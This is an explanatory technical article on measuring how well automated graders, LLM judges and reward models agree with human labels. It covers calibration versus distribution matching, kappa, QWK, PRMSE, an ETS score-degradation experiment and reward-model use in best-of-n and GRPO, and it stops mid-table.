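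The law of total variance shows how calibration limits the spread of a grader's scores. Let x be the grader's score and y the label, with standard deviations σx and σy.

1. The variance of the labels has two parts. One is the variance of the average label from one score to another. The other is the average variance of the labels among items with the same score.
2. If the grader is calibrated, the average label at score x is x itself. The variance of these averages is then σx², so σy² = σx² + the average variance left within each score.
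3. The covariance of scores and labels depends only on the average label at each score. For a calibrated grader it is therefore the covariance of x with itself, σx².
4. Correlation is the covariance divided by both SDs, so r = σx²/(σxσy) = σx/σy.

Hence the SD of a calibrated grader's scores is the labels' SD multiplied by r, the correlation between scores and labels (σx = r·σy). The two-mark grader's scores have an SD of 1.2 and the labels have an SD of 1.41, so its correlation with the labels is 1.2/1.41 = 0.85.

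If a calibrated grader's scores have the same SD as the labels, the variance of the scores accounts for all the variance of the labels. Items with the same score must then have the same label, and calibration means that label equals the score. So a grader whose scores have the same distribution as the labels must be miscalibrated if it makes any errors.

Even the best possible forecasts vary less than the outcomes when the outcomes are partly unpredictable. In one of Gneiting and Resin's examples, the outcome is a signal with a variance of 1 plus unpredictable noise with a variance of 1. The best possible forecast is the signal itself, which has an SD of 1, compared with 1.41 for the outcomes. Its MSE is 1. Multiplying the forecasts by 1.41 to match the outcomes' SD would raise the MSE to about 1.17.

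Matching the label distribution typically makes a grader's high scores too high and its low scores too low. If the relation between scores and labels is roughly a straight line, items that a matched grader scores one point above the mean have labels that average only r points above it, where r is the correlation between scores and labels. With a mean of 3 and a correlation of 0.7, essays scored 5 would have labels averaging 4.4, and essays scored 1 would have labels averaging 1.6.

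### The cost of matching the spread

The best linear rescaling of a grader's scores multiplies each score's distance from the grader's mean by r·σy/σx and adds the label mean. If the grader matches the labels' mean and SD, the rescaling multiplies each distance by r. With a mean of 3 and a correlation r of 0.5, a 5 becomes a 4 and a 1 becomes a 2.

In units of the label variance, the rescaled scores have an MSE of 1 − r², and the matched scores have an MSE of 2(1 − r). Giving every item the label mean results in an MSE of 1.

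| Correlation with labels | MSE of matched grader, 2(1 − r) | MSE after best linear rescaling, 1 − r² | Extra error from matching, (1 − r)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

At a correlation of 0.9, matching the human distribution adds very little squared error, so it is a reasonable choice for anyone with a good reason to want that distribution. At 0.7, the usual minimum in testing, the matched grader has 18% more squared error than the same scores would have if rescaled. Below the break-even correlation of 0.5, the matched grader does worse than the constant, but the rescaled scores still beat the constant unless the correlation is zero. A matched grader at 0.3 therefore has useful information about the items, but its scores are spread too widely.

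The last column of the table also appears in a skill score that Murphy published in 1988 and that climpred, a software package for evaluating climate predictions, includes. It can be written as

skill = r² − (r − σx/σy)² − ((μx − μy)/σy)²

where skill is the proportional improvement in MSE over always predicting the mean. The second term is a penalty for having the wrong spread. It is zero when σx is r times σy, and (1 − r)² when the SDs are equal.

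Developers can sometimes do better than linear rescaling. For Grader A, rescaling would lower the MSE only from 0.4 to 0.38, while replacing each score with the average label of the items that received it would lower the MSE to 0.2. But estimating a separate average for every score takes more labels than fitting a straight line, which has only two parameters.

*TIGER* (2026) trains reward models to predict how researchers rate research ideas, and it handles ranking and scale separately. It first selects a version of each reward model by how often it orders pairs of ideas correctly and how often its highest-scored idea is in the researcher's top-rated group. It then fits a linear rescaling on the training predictions, with a positive multiplier so that the order cannot change. Because a model's predictions usually correlate better with labels it has trained on, this rescaling may leave the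 scores for new ideas too spread out.

Accurate, narrow scores have a drawback because few of them pass a high cut-off set for the labels. Suppose that labels and scores both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.7. About 2.3% of the labels lie more than two label SDs above the mean, but only 0.2% of the calibrated scores do. A university that awarded a prize for every mark above that line would give less than a tenth as many prizes if it used the grader's scores. It could fix this without stretching the scores, either by lowering the cut-off or by giving the prize to the top 2.3%.

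### Judges that sample their scores

When climate scientists estimated local weather from large-scale patterns, a technique called downscaling, their estimates also varied too little from day to day. IPCC's *Working Group I*, the part of the UN climate panel that assesses the physical science, describes two remedies. Inflation multiplies the variation by a suitable factor, much as rescaling to the human SD does. Randomisation adds the missing variation as noise.

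Inflation assumes that large-scale weather accounts for all local variability. That assumption is false in practice, as von Storch (1999) argued in *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling*, which recommends randomised methods instead. Others in the field have defended inflation. Randomisation suits someone who needs a realistic series of local weather, such as an engineer testing a drainage system, but it is a poor way to get the best estimate for a particular day.

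Sampling a score from a language model resembles randomisation. An LLM judge assigns a probability to each possible score, and in many set-ups the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a judge cannot distinguish between essays that people score at 2 and essays that people score at 4, and the two kinds are equally common. If its probabilities are right, it gives 2 half the time and 4 half the time. Its histogram matches the human one, but it is two points off on half the essays, for an MSE of 2. Giving every essay a 3 would reduce the MSE to 1, but the histogram would look nothing like the human one.

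Sampling a score instead of using the expected score doubles the MSE for any judge whose probabilities are right. The expected score is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If its correlation with the labels is r, its MSE is 1 − r² in units of label variance. A sampled score adds an independent error of the same size, so its MSE is 2(1 − r²) and its correlation with the labels falls to r². At r = 0.7, the MSE is 1.02 for sampled scores, 0.6 for expected scores stretched to the labels' SD and 0.51 for unstretched expected scores. Sampling has a higher MSE than always giving the mean label whenever r is below about 0.71.

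Averaging several draws recovers most of the lost accuracy. With k draws per item, the MSE is (1 − r²)(1 + 1/k), so using three draws instead of one cuts the extra error from 100% to 33% of 1 − r². The averages also have a narrower spread than single draws, so the histogram matches the human one less closely as the scores become more accurate.

Developers can compute the expected score instead of drawing one. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *WILDREWARD* with a reward model trained on how chatbot users reacted to responses. They sorted the reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The reward model estimates the probability that a response exceeds each level, and its score is the expected level.

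Calibration and matching do not conflict if a grader reports its full set of probabilities for each item. Gneiting and Resin prove that if the labels of items with the same reported distribution follow that distribution, then the average reported distribution must equal the overall label distribution. A mismatch therefore indicates a fault in such a grader, although calibration requires some mismatch in a grader that gives single scores.

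### Why a narrow spread is not proof of calibration

A narrower spread than the labels does not mean that a grader is probably calibrated. The generous grader's scores have half the SD of the labels, but with a correlation of 1 they should have the full SD. Many auto-raters bunch their essay marks in the middle of the scale or near the top, and that spread can easily be too narrow for the information the marks contain. If σx is smaller than r·σy, the scores understate the differences between items and developers should spread them out.

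At the other extreme, shrinking Grader B's scores to a tenth of their distance from 3 would make their spread very narrow but leave their correlation with the labels at zero. Grader B would be calibrated only if its spread were zero. The right spread depends on r, so finding it requires pairing scores with labels.

A grader whose scores have an SD of exactly r·σy can still be miscalibrated. Suppose it gives equal numbers of essays scores of 2, 3 and 4, and the labels for these groups average 2.25, 2.5 and 4.25. The overall means agree, and the best-fit line for predicting labels from scores has a slope of 1, which is equivalent to the scores having an SD of r·σy. But the essays scored 3 have an average label half a point below their score. In Van Calster and colleagues' hierarchy, this roughly corresponds to passing at the weak level and failing at the moderate level.

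A similar problem arises when forecasters issue whole distributions. A distribution's sharpness, or narrowness, depends only on the forecast, so a forecaster can make the distribution as narrow as they like without knowing anything about the outcome. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend comparing sharpness only "subject to calibration", and *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) likewise does not regard sharpness as a useful measure for miscalibrated forecasters.

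### How far the properties separate in practice

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compares two auto-raters of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). G-Eval uses a general marking scheme written by hand. RubricForge starts from that scheme and repeatedly revises it by showing a model the marking mistakes made on labelled examples. Both used the same small language model as the judge. The labels came from programs that checked what the agents had done.

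On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, G-Eval nearly matched the true label distribution but could not distinguish successes from failures. Agents succeeded in 10 of 62 attempts (16.1%), and G-Eval passed 11 (17.7%). Two of those 11 were real successes, about as many as 11 random picks would have found, and its AUC was 0.500. Its accuracy was 72.6%, compared with an average of 71.9% for random passes at the same rate and 83.9% for marking every attempt as a failure.

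RubricForge passed eight attempts, so its pass rate was further from the true one than G-Eval's. Like G-Eval, it passed two real successes, but it passed six failures where G-Eval passed nine. Comparing pass rates would have missed this apparent improvement, but it amounts to only three attempts, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. RubricForge's AUC was 0.485, so it couldn't tell successes from failures on these tasks either.

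The same judges also scored 56 attempts at WebShop, a simulated shopping task in which the label runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the purchase fits the request. RubricForge had a higher Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, than G-Eval (0.410 against 0.370), but also a higher average absolute error (0.336 against 0.288). According to Quinn and colleagues, RubricForge tends to give decisive scores such as 0.2 and 1.0, which they think helps its ranking but moves its scores further from the gradual labels.

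The evidence is much stronger for the gap in absolute error, which was 0.048 (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.083), than for the gap in rank correlation. Quinn and colleagues report no test for the latter, which was 0.04 and could easily be chance with 56 items. They also call absolute error "calibration", although it reflects both calibration and discrimination. Still, the example shows that two reasonable measures can favour different graders on the same items. A developer who wanted to pick the best attempt would use a different measure from one who wanted to report an average score.

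Well-calibrated reward models tend to be accurate too, but the correlation is imperfect. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) studied models tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the best of four responses. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, and calculated the ECE of these probabilities. The correlation between calibration and accuracy was strongest for safety questions and for spotting off-topic responses. It was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because a small mistake in these tasks can make an entire response wrong.

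Accuracy and this kind of calibration need not agree. Doubling all of a reward model's scores leaves its choices unchanged, but scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response, while 4 and 2 imply 88%. If people prefer that response 73% of the time, the doubled scores are overconfident but just as accurate. The correlation that Thies and colleagues found therefore reflects how developers currently train reward models. It also has no bearing on matched means, because both measures depend only on score differences.

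Peng and colleagues provide limited evidence that a reward model can be better calibrated than another but less accurate, because they measured calibration and the lower accuracy on different benchmarks. On the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench, their reward model had an ECE of 2.76%, against 8.81% for an older model called ArmoRM. The two sizes of their model were also more accurate there, at 77.0% and 78.4% against 71.5%. They were less accurate than ArmoRM on the original RewardBench, where they scored 83.6% and 86.0% against its 90.4%.

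The AUC test is more informative about whether scores are comparable across prompts. It used 948 responses from different conversations and measured how well a reward model scored responses that users liked above responses that they disliked. Reward models trained on pairs of responses did clearly worse than the one trained on the four levels. This is consistent with the Bradley-Terry formula, which does not require scores for different prompts to be comparable. But the test favored the four-level model, because its training labels and the test labels came from the same process, in which a language model inferred satisfaction from what users wrote next.

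### Averages grouped by human rating

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, uses "calibrated" in yet another way. The developers had trained reward models on pairs of responses and wanted to know whether a single response's score was meaningful by itself. They collected test prompts and had three people rate the quality of each answer from 1 to 7. They then plotted the average reward at each human rating, separately for helpfulness and safety. They concluded that the reward models were "well calibrated with human preference" and that the reward could be used to score individual answers.

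If the average reward rises with the human rating, the reward model discriminates to some degree. A plot of this relationship is far better evidence than two overlaid histograms, because shuffling the rewards among the answers would flatten the line but leave the histograms unchanged. However, the plot does not show whether the model is calibrated, which would require the average human rating at each reward.

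The two kinds of plot can look quite different for the same grader, and only a perfect grader can look right in both. The two-mark grader is calibrated, but its average score is 1.8 for essays labelled 1, 3 for essays labelled 3 and 4.2 for essays labelled 5. A reader who saw these averages plotted by label might conclude that the grader scores bad essays too high and good ones too low. For the average score to equal the label at every label, a grader's scores would need an SD of σy/r. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 43% larger than the SD of the labels and about twice the SD of calibrated scores.

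Averages also don't show how much the groups overlap. Suppose the rewards for answers rated 4 and answers rated 6 follow bell curves with the same SD, and the average for the 6s is one SD higher. A randomly chosen 6 would then get a higher reward than a randomly chosen 4 only 76% of the time, or 64% if the gap were half an SD. With enough answers in each group, the line of averages would rise smoothly in both cases. The *Llama 2* plots include shaded bands one SD either side of the line, which are the first thing to check when deciding how far to trust a single score.

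## Measures of per-item agreement

Measures of per-item agreement can detect errors that don't show up when comparing label distributions, but they don't all detect the same ones. In the ten-essay example, Graders A and B both match the label distribution and give the right score to 60% of the essays, but A's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 0.9 and B's is 0. Grader A's other scores are off by one point, while Grader B's are off by two or four.

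The table shows the main measures for those two graders, for the generous grader (which ranks the essays perfectly but scores them a point too high on average), and for a grader that gives every essay a 3.

| Measure | Grader A | Grader B | Generous | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correlation (r) | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | Undefined |
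| QWK and Lin's coefficient | 0.90 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | 0.91 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Bland-Altman limits | −1.2 to 1.2 | −3.9 to 3.9 | −0.4 to 2.4 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| PRMSE, if the labels contain no error | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Exact agreement is the share of items on which the grader's score equals the label. It is easy to understand, but it treats a miss by one point and a miss by four points alike. Many studies therefore also report adjacent agreement, the share of scores within one point of the label, which is 100% for Grader A and 60% for Grader B. Adjacent agreement means little on a short scale. If scores run from 0 to 2, a grader that always gives a 1 has 100% adjacent agreement.

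Some exact agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement to expect if the grader's scores were unrelated to the labels. It is calculated by multiplying the share of labels at each score by the share of grader scores at that score, then adding up the products. In the ten-essay example every share is 0.2, so Pₑ is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and kappa is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5 for both A and B. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Like exact agreement, Cohen's kappa does not account for the size of an error.

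Kappa can reach 1 only if the marginal distributions match, but matching marginals do not determine its value. For example, Grader C, which reverses the order of the essays, has matching marginals but a kappa of 0.

### Skewed labels

Raw agreement can be high simply because most items have the same label. Suppose people and a grader each accept 90 of 100 answers:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
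|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| People reject | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The grader and the reference labels agree on 90 of the 100 answers. If their decisions were independent, they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The grader's label distribution matches the reference exactly and its raw agreement looks good, but it rejects only half of the bad answers.

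Three other graders with the same raw agreement have quite different kappas:

| Grader and set of 100 answers | Bad answers caught | Good answers rejected | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% error rate, 50 bad answers | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% error rate, 10 bad answers | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 90% | 76% | 0.59 |
| Matched marginals, 10 bad answers | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
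| Accepts everything, 10 bad answers | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low although observed agreement is high. In the first two rows, the grader errs at the same rate on good and bad answers in both sets, yet its kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.59 because bad answers are rarer in the second. So a kappa from one dataset is hard to compare with a kappa from another that has a different mix of labels.

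Within the skewed set, though, kappa is more informative than raw agreement, which is the same for a grader that catches nine bad answers and one that catches none. The grader that catches nine also has a higher kappa than the grader whose label distribution matches people's, even though it rejects 18 answers and people reject only ten. Printing the full table of labels against scores removes the need to choose a measure, since readers can calculate any of these from it.

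### QWK, Lin's coefficient and the ICC

QWK counts an error by the square of its size. Tian and colleagues give the usual formula:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ)/(Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the share of items with label i and grader score j, Eᵢⱼ is the share to expect by chance, and wᵢⱼ is (i − j)² divided by a constant that cancels out. The top of the fraction is then the MSE, and the bottom is the average MSE after shuffling the scores, which equals σx² + σy² + (μx − μy)². Writing the MSE in terms of means, SDs and correlation gives

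QWK = 2rσxσy/(σx² + σy² + (μx − μy)²)

This is also the formula for the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989 for measurements on a continuous scale. (Software packages can differ slightly in small samples, depending on whether they divide by n or n − 1.)

QWK and Lin's coefficient both equal r multiplied by a factor that depends only on the marginals. That factor is 1 when the grader's mean and SD equal those of the labels, and smaller otherwise, so both coefficients reduce to r when the means and SDs match. For any given positive correlation, matching the labels' mean and SD therefore gives the highest possible QWK.

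A high quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) depends mainly on a high correlation, because moderate mismatches in mean or SD lower it only slightly. With equal SDs, a standardized mean difference (SMD) at the usual limit of 0.15 lowers QWK by about 1%, and an SMD of 0.5 lowers it by 11%. With equal means, an SD 40% too large lowers it by about 5%.

QWK can be higher for the less accurate of two sets of scores. A calibrated grader whose correlation with the labels is 0.7 has a narrower spread than the labels, and its QWK is 0.66. Stretching its scores to the labels' SD raises QWK to 0.70 but increases the squared error by 18%. A testing programme that requires a QWK of 0.70 would reject the calibrated scores and accept the stretched ones. Programmes that use this threshold should probably check the squared error too.

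The intraclass correlation (ICC) extends this kind of comparison to any number of raters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use its absolute-agreement form:

ICC = (I − E)/(I + (k − 1)E + k(R − E)/n)

I, R and E are mean squares from an analysis of variance of n items scored by k raters. I measures the variation between items, R the variation between raters' average scores, and E the remaining variation. If the raters differ in severity, R is large and the ICC falls. With two raters and many items, the ICC is almost the same as Lin's coefficient, so it too approaches r when the marginals match.

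A study should state which ICC it used. The consistency form leaves out R and so ignores differences in severity, which gives the generous grader 0.80 instead of 0.60. Versions for the average of several raters normally give higher values than the version for a single rater.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

The generous grader gives the right score to only two essays in ten, but its scores have a correlation of 1 with the labels because correlation does not depend on the mean or spread of the scores.

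Scores that correlate well with the correct scores can also be inaccurate because their spread is too wide. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated graders by adding random error to the correct scores of 10,000 imaginary responses. The worst graders' scores had a correlation of .71 with the correct scores, just above the usual testing threshold. Yet their squared error was only 1% lower than if every response had been given the mean score, because half the variance in their scores was random error and the scores had not been shrunk toward the mean to allow for it.

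*Judge's Verdict* makes the same argument about LLM judges and tests 54 of them on 1,994 answers, each marked by three people. Of the 36 judges whose correlation with the human average reached .80, 27 also passed a second test based on Cohen's kappa. To pass, a judge's agreement with the three people had to be no more than one standard deviation below the people's average agreement with each other, which was .801. One judge passed with a kappa of .753, while another failed with .754. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, so it is an unreliable basis for a cut-off.

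The results support the second test less strongly than they appear to, because a correlation threshold of .825 would have selected the same judges. The 27 judges that passed had correlations from .826 to .880, and the nine that failed had correlations from .800 to .823. A judge can correlate well and still be too harsh, but on this three-level scale, with correct answers to compare against, severity seems to have varied too little among the better judges to change the selection.

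### Errors in score points

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between grader score and label:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Mean absolute error (MAE) is measured in score points, which makes it easier to interpret than a kappa. Two errors of one point count as much as one error of two points. A mismatch between the label distributions sets a minimum MAE. Matching the distributions removes that minimum, but the MAE can still be large.

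MAE alone cannot show whether a grader tells items apart. Grader B and the constant grader both have an MAE of 1.2. When labels vary little, even a constant score has a small error, and Li, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this happens with real judges. They had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks on a 0-to-5 scale, then compared the two groups' average scores. The average error was 8.5% of the scale for answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 13.0% for ToxiGen, a set of statements to check for toxicity. But the ICC was far lower for MT-Bench, at .517 against .862.

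The ICC has the opposite weakness, since it can rise when the items differ more, even if the grader has not improved. Three of the six benchmarks had ICCs below .60, yet the ICC across all 150 items was .853, probably because differences between benchmarks increased the spread among items. The ICC for each benchmark is uncertain because it rests on only 25 items, but a developer who plans to use a judge on one kind of task still needs the ICC for that task.

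Bland-Altman limits show how large individual errors are likely to be. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman developed them for comparing two methods of medical measurement:

limits = mean difference ± 1.96 × SD of the differences

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between the limits. When the two label distributions match, the limits are centred on zero and their half-width is 1.96σ√(2(1 − r)), where σ is the SD of the labels and r is the correlation. For labels with the same SD as in the ten-essay example, a matched grader with a correlation of 0.7 has limits of about ±2.1 points. A teacher would find limits that wide alarming on a scale from 1 to 5, although a correlation of 0.7 is the usual minimum in testing.

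The limits assume that errors are about equally large everywhere on the scale. To check this, researchers plot each difference against the average of the two scores. A slope in the plot needs careful interpretation because it indicates unequal SDs, so a calibrated grader, whose scores vary less than the labels, will produce a slope, while Grader B will not.

### Correcting for unreliable labels

The measures so far count every difference from the label as the grader's error. But people often give the same response different scores, so some of the difference is error in the label. Classical test theory treats a label as a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average that a response would get from a very large number of raters. (Responses that have no single right score are a separate problem.)

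Random error in the labels lowers their correlation with the grader's scores, and two human ratings per response are enough to correct for it:

1. Random rating errors are unrelated to the grader's scores, so they do not change the covariance between scores and labels.
2. They do increase the variance of the labels. The share of label variance that comes from true scores equals the correlation between two human raters, h.
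3. The grader's correlation with the labels is therefore its correlation with the true scores multiplied by √h.

Dividing the grader's observed correlation with a single rater by √h, where h is the correlation between two raters, gives the disattenuated correlation, which estimates the grader's correlation with the true scores. If both correlations are .70, the disattenuated correlation is .70/√.70 = .84.

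The correction for unreliable raters can be large. Loukina and colleagues compared one set of simulated machine scores with the average of two raters. The correlation was .69 when the raters agreed poorly with each other and .86 when they agreed well. Testing organisations often try to allow for rater quality by subtracting machine-human agreement from human-human agreement, but in the simulation this difference also changed with rater quality, from −.05 to −.30. When graders were evaluated against different raters, some almost perfect graders ranked below mediocre ones.

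The disattenuated correlation still ignores mean and spread. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) includes them:

PRMSE = 1 − (average of (x − T)²)/variance of T

Here x is the grader's score and T the true score. PRMSE is 1 for perfect predictions of the true scores, 0 for predictions no better than their mean, and negative for anything worse. It has the same form as Murphy's skill score, with the true score in place of the label:

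PRMSE = ρ² − ((μx − μT)/σT)² − (ρ − σx/σT)²

where ρ is the disattenuated correlation.

Nobody can observe true scores, but their variance and the grader's squared error can be estimated from responses with two or more ratings. RSMTool, a software package for evaluating automated scoring, estimates the variance of the raters' errors from how much they disagree about the same response. It then takes the squared difference between grader and raters and subtracts the part that those errors would produce.

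A grader whose scores match the labels' mean and SD has a PRMSE of (2r − 1)/h, where r is its correlation with a single human rating and h is the reliability of that rating. With r = .70 and h = .80, the PRMSE is .50, compared with .61 for the same scores after the best linear rescaling. The PRMSE is negative whenever r is below .50, regardless of h, so unreliable labels do not excuse a matched grader with a correlation that low.

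A grader whose score distribution matches noisy labels reproduces the extra spread caused by the raters' errors. In Loukina and colleagues' simulation, the true scores had an SD of 0.74, but scores from the least reliable group of raters had an SD of 1.14. A perfect grader would seem far too cautious compared with those raters, yet stretching its scores to match their SD would lower its PRMSE from 1 to about 0.7.

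These corrections assume that the raters' errors are random and independent. If all the raters favour long essays, that preference becomes part of the true score, and a grader with the same bias will look accurate. Estimates based on only a few double-scored responses can also be unstable, and a disattenuated correlation can exceed 1.

### The ETS experiment

Casabianca and colleagues at ETS, a large testing organisation, tested how much a poor grader damages students' final scores. They used an English-language test that 11,532 school pupils had taken, and altered the automated scores for one writing item, which asked pupils to describe a picture and was scored from 0 to 2. The other writing items used human scores. Two people had scored the responses of 568 pupils, and their ratings of the picture item correlated at .823.

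The original automated scores were very good, with a disattenuated correlation of .993. Their QWK was .896, and even a perfect grader could correlate at only √.823 = .907 with a single rater's scores.

To lower the correlation with the true scores, the researchers multiplied each standardized score by a number π between .95 and .70, added random noise multiplied by √(1 − π²), and converted the result back to the item's scale with a narrower spread. This multiplied the correlation by roughly π. They then recalculated every pupil's result, including on a shortened test where the item was worth 8.7% of the available points.

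The first four columns of results in the table describe the item. The last three compare pupils' results on the shortened test with results from human ratings alone. RMSD, the root mean squared difference, indicates the typical size of the change in a pupil's score.

| π | Item mean | Item SD | QWK | PRMSE | Mean difference | RMSD | Same performance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.44 | 0.62 | .896 | .986 | −0.12 | 7.92 | 98.8% |
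| .95 | 1.45 | 0.60 | .843 | .882 | −0.33 | 8.14 | 98.6% |
| .90 | 1.44 | 0.59 | .791 | .788 | −0.05 | 11.88 | 97.6% |
| .85 | 1.44 | 0.57 | .737 | .701 | −0.06 | 14.17 | 96.7% |
| .80 | 1.43 | 0.55 | .672 | .603 | 0.16 | 16.08 | 95.8% |
| .75 | 1.42 | 0.54 | .617 | .528 | 0.05 | 15.22 | 90.5% |
| .70 | 1.41 | 0.52 | .565 | .464 | −0.10 | 16.72 | 90.0% |

With the most noise, PRMSE fell from .986 to .464 and QWK from .896 to .565, but the item mean moved only from 1.44 to 1.41. Pupils' final scores also barely changed on average, with a mean difference of −0.10 points from the human-based scores. But the RMSD was 16.72 points, more than a fifth of the SD of pupils' scores, and one pupil in ten moved to a different performance level. Some pupils gained and others lost, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average.

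Comparing the spreads would have caught part of the problem, since the item's SD fell from 0.62 to 0.52. But a developer could easily have removed this difference in spread by rescaling the scores to the human mean and SD. By the formulas above, rescaling the noisiest scores this way would raise their QWK, the usual measure of agreement, to about .62, but lower their PRMSE, which measures how well they predict the true scores, to about .29.

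The original scores show the same conflict. Matching them to the human mean and SD raised QWK from .896 to .900 and lowered PRMSE from .986 to .980. These changes are tiny because the correlation is so high.

Other changes lowered PRMSE but harmed the final scores less. Stretching the item's scores lowered PRMSE to .678, but the RMSD on the shortened test was 8.19, barely above the 7.92 for the unaltered scores. Adding a large constant to every score gave a PRMSE of .661 and an RMSD of 8.04, although 7.8% of pupils changed performance level. Adding noise lowered PRMSE only to .701 but raised the RMSD to 14.17. The researchers refitted the test's scoring model each time, which probably absorbed much of the shift and stretch but could not remove noise. Two graders with the same PRMSE can therefore have very different effects on final scores, so it helps to report the correlation separately.

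Casabianca and colleagues suggest that a PRMSE of .70 might be a minimum for using automated scores without further evidence. However, they altered only one item, using random noise. A real grader's errors may vary with essay length or a pupil's dialect, and such errors would not cancel out across items as random errors tend to.

They also mention an item with a QWK of .86 and an SMD of .01 but a PRMSE of only .25. The grader's scores on this item would pass the usual checks but predict true scores poorly. The example is puzzling, because if both QWK and PRMSE describe the same scores and the means are equal, a QWK of .86 implies a PRMSE of at least about .43. The two figures may come from different samples, or from rounded and unrounded scores, so the example doesn't show how far the measures can diverge on a single dataset.

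### How recent studies report agreement

Recent studies of LLM graders use several of these measures, and their results vary widely. In their review of essay scoring, Li and colleagues found QWKs from 0.00 to 0.97 and correlations from 0.05 to 0.91. The correlations tended to be somewhat higher, as expected from the formula for QWK, though the two sets of figures mostly come from different studies. Some studies reported only their best result, so the published figures probably overstate typical agreement.

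Tian and colleagues reported exact agreement, QWK, PRMSE and MAE together for four language models that marked answers from Massachusetts state tests. Some of their results are:

| Model and task | Exact agreement | MAE | QWK | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mathematics | 83.9% | 0.168 | .951 | .946 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.9% | 0.505 | .808 | .730 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reading | 51.3% | 0.504 | .890 | .941 |
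| Claude Haiku 4.5, reading | 52.0% | 0.552 | .841 | .834 |
| GPT-5 Mini, reading | 26.4% | 1.064 | .564 | .295 |

Sonnet's marks differed from the official marks by almost the same amount in mathematics and reading, about half a point on average, but its QWK and PRMSE were much higher in reading. This is probably because the reading scores varied more, which the reported errors and QWKs also imply. An error of half a point changes the order of pupils less when their scores are further apart. Looking only at QWK could therefore give the mistaken impression that Sonnet's marks were closer to the official marks in reading.

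GPT-5 Mini's QWK of .564 in reading counts as "moderate" agreement on a scale quoted in Li and colleagues' review. Its PRMSE of .295 is less reassuring because the scores removed less than a third of the squared error left by giving every answer the mean score. The reading results come from 110 to 128 answers per model, enough to show that GPT-5 Mini was poor but too few to separate Haiku's exact agreement from Sonnet's.

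Published figures also depend on which responses and scores the researchers include. According to RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the software leaves out responses with a human score of zero by default and calculates its main measures for six versions of the machine scores. Removing the zeros changes the label distribution, which in turn changes kappa, QWK and the correlation.

Readers can calculate most of these measures if a study reports six numbers: the means and SDs of the grader's scores and the labels, the correlation between grader and label, and the correlation between two human raters. They can use these to calculate QWK, Lin's coefficient, the MSE, the Bland-Altman limits and PRMSE, and to work out what rescaling would change. Exact agreement, Cohen's kappa and MAE require the full table of scores against labels.

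## Ranking accuracy and the uses of reward models

Developers mostly use a reward model to compare responses to the same prompt, so it needs to give better responses higher scores. Its average score and the overall histogram of its scores don't affect these comparisons. A reward model can therefore match the label distribution and still get every comparison wrong, and its scores don't have to look anything like the labels for it to get them all right.

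### Selecting responses and training on them

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

In reinforcement learning, the scores steer the training of a language model, which researchers call the policy. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, for example eight.
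2. The reward model scores each response.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each score. The result is the response's advantage.
4. An update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

Adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes neither the highest-scoring response nor any advantage. Suppose people label three responses to each of two prompts, and two reward models score them:

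| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Mean | SD | r over all six | Response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 0.96 | | |
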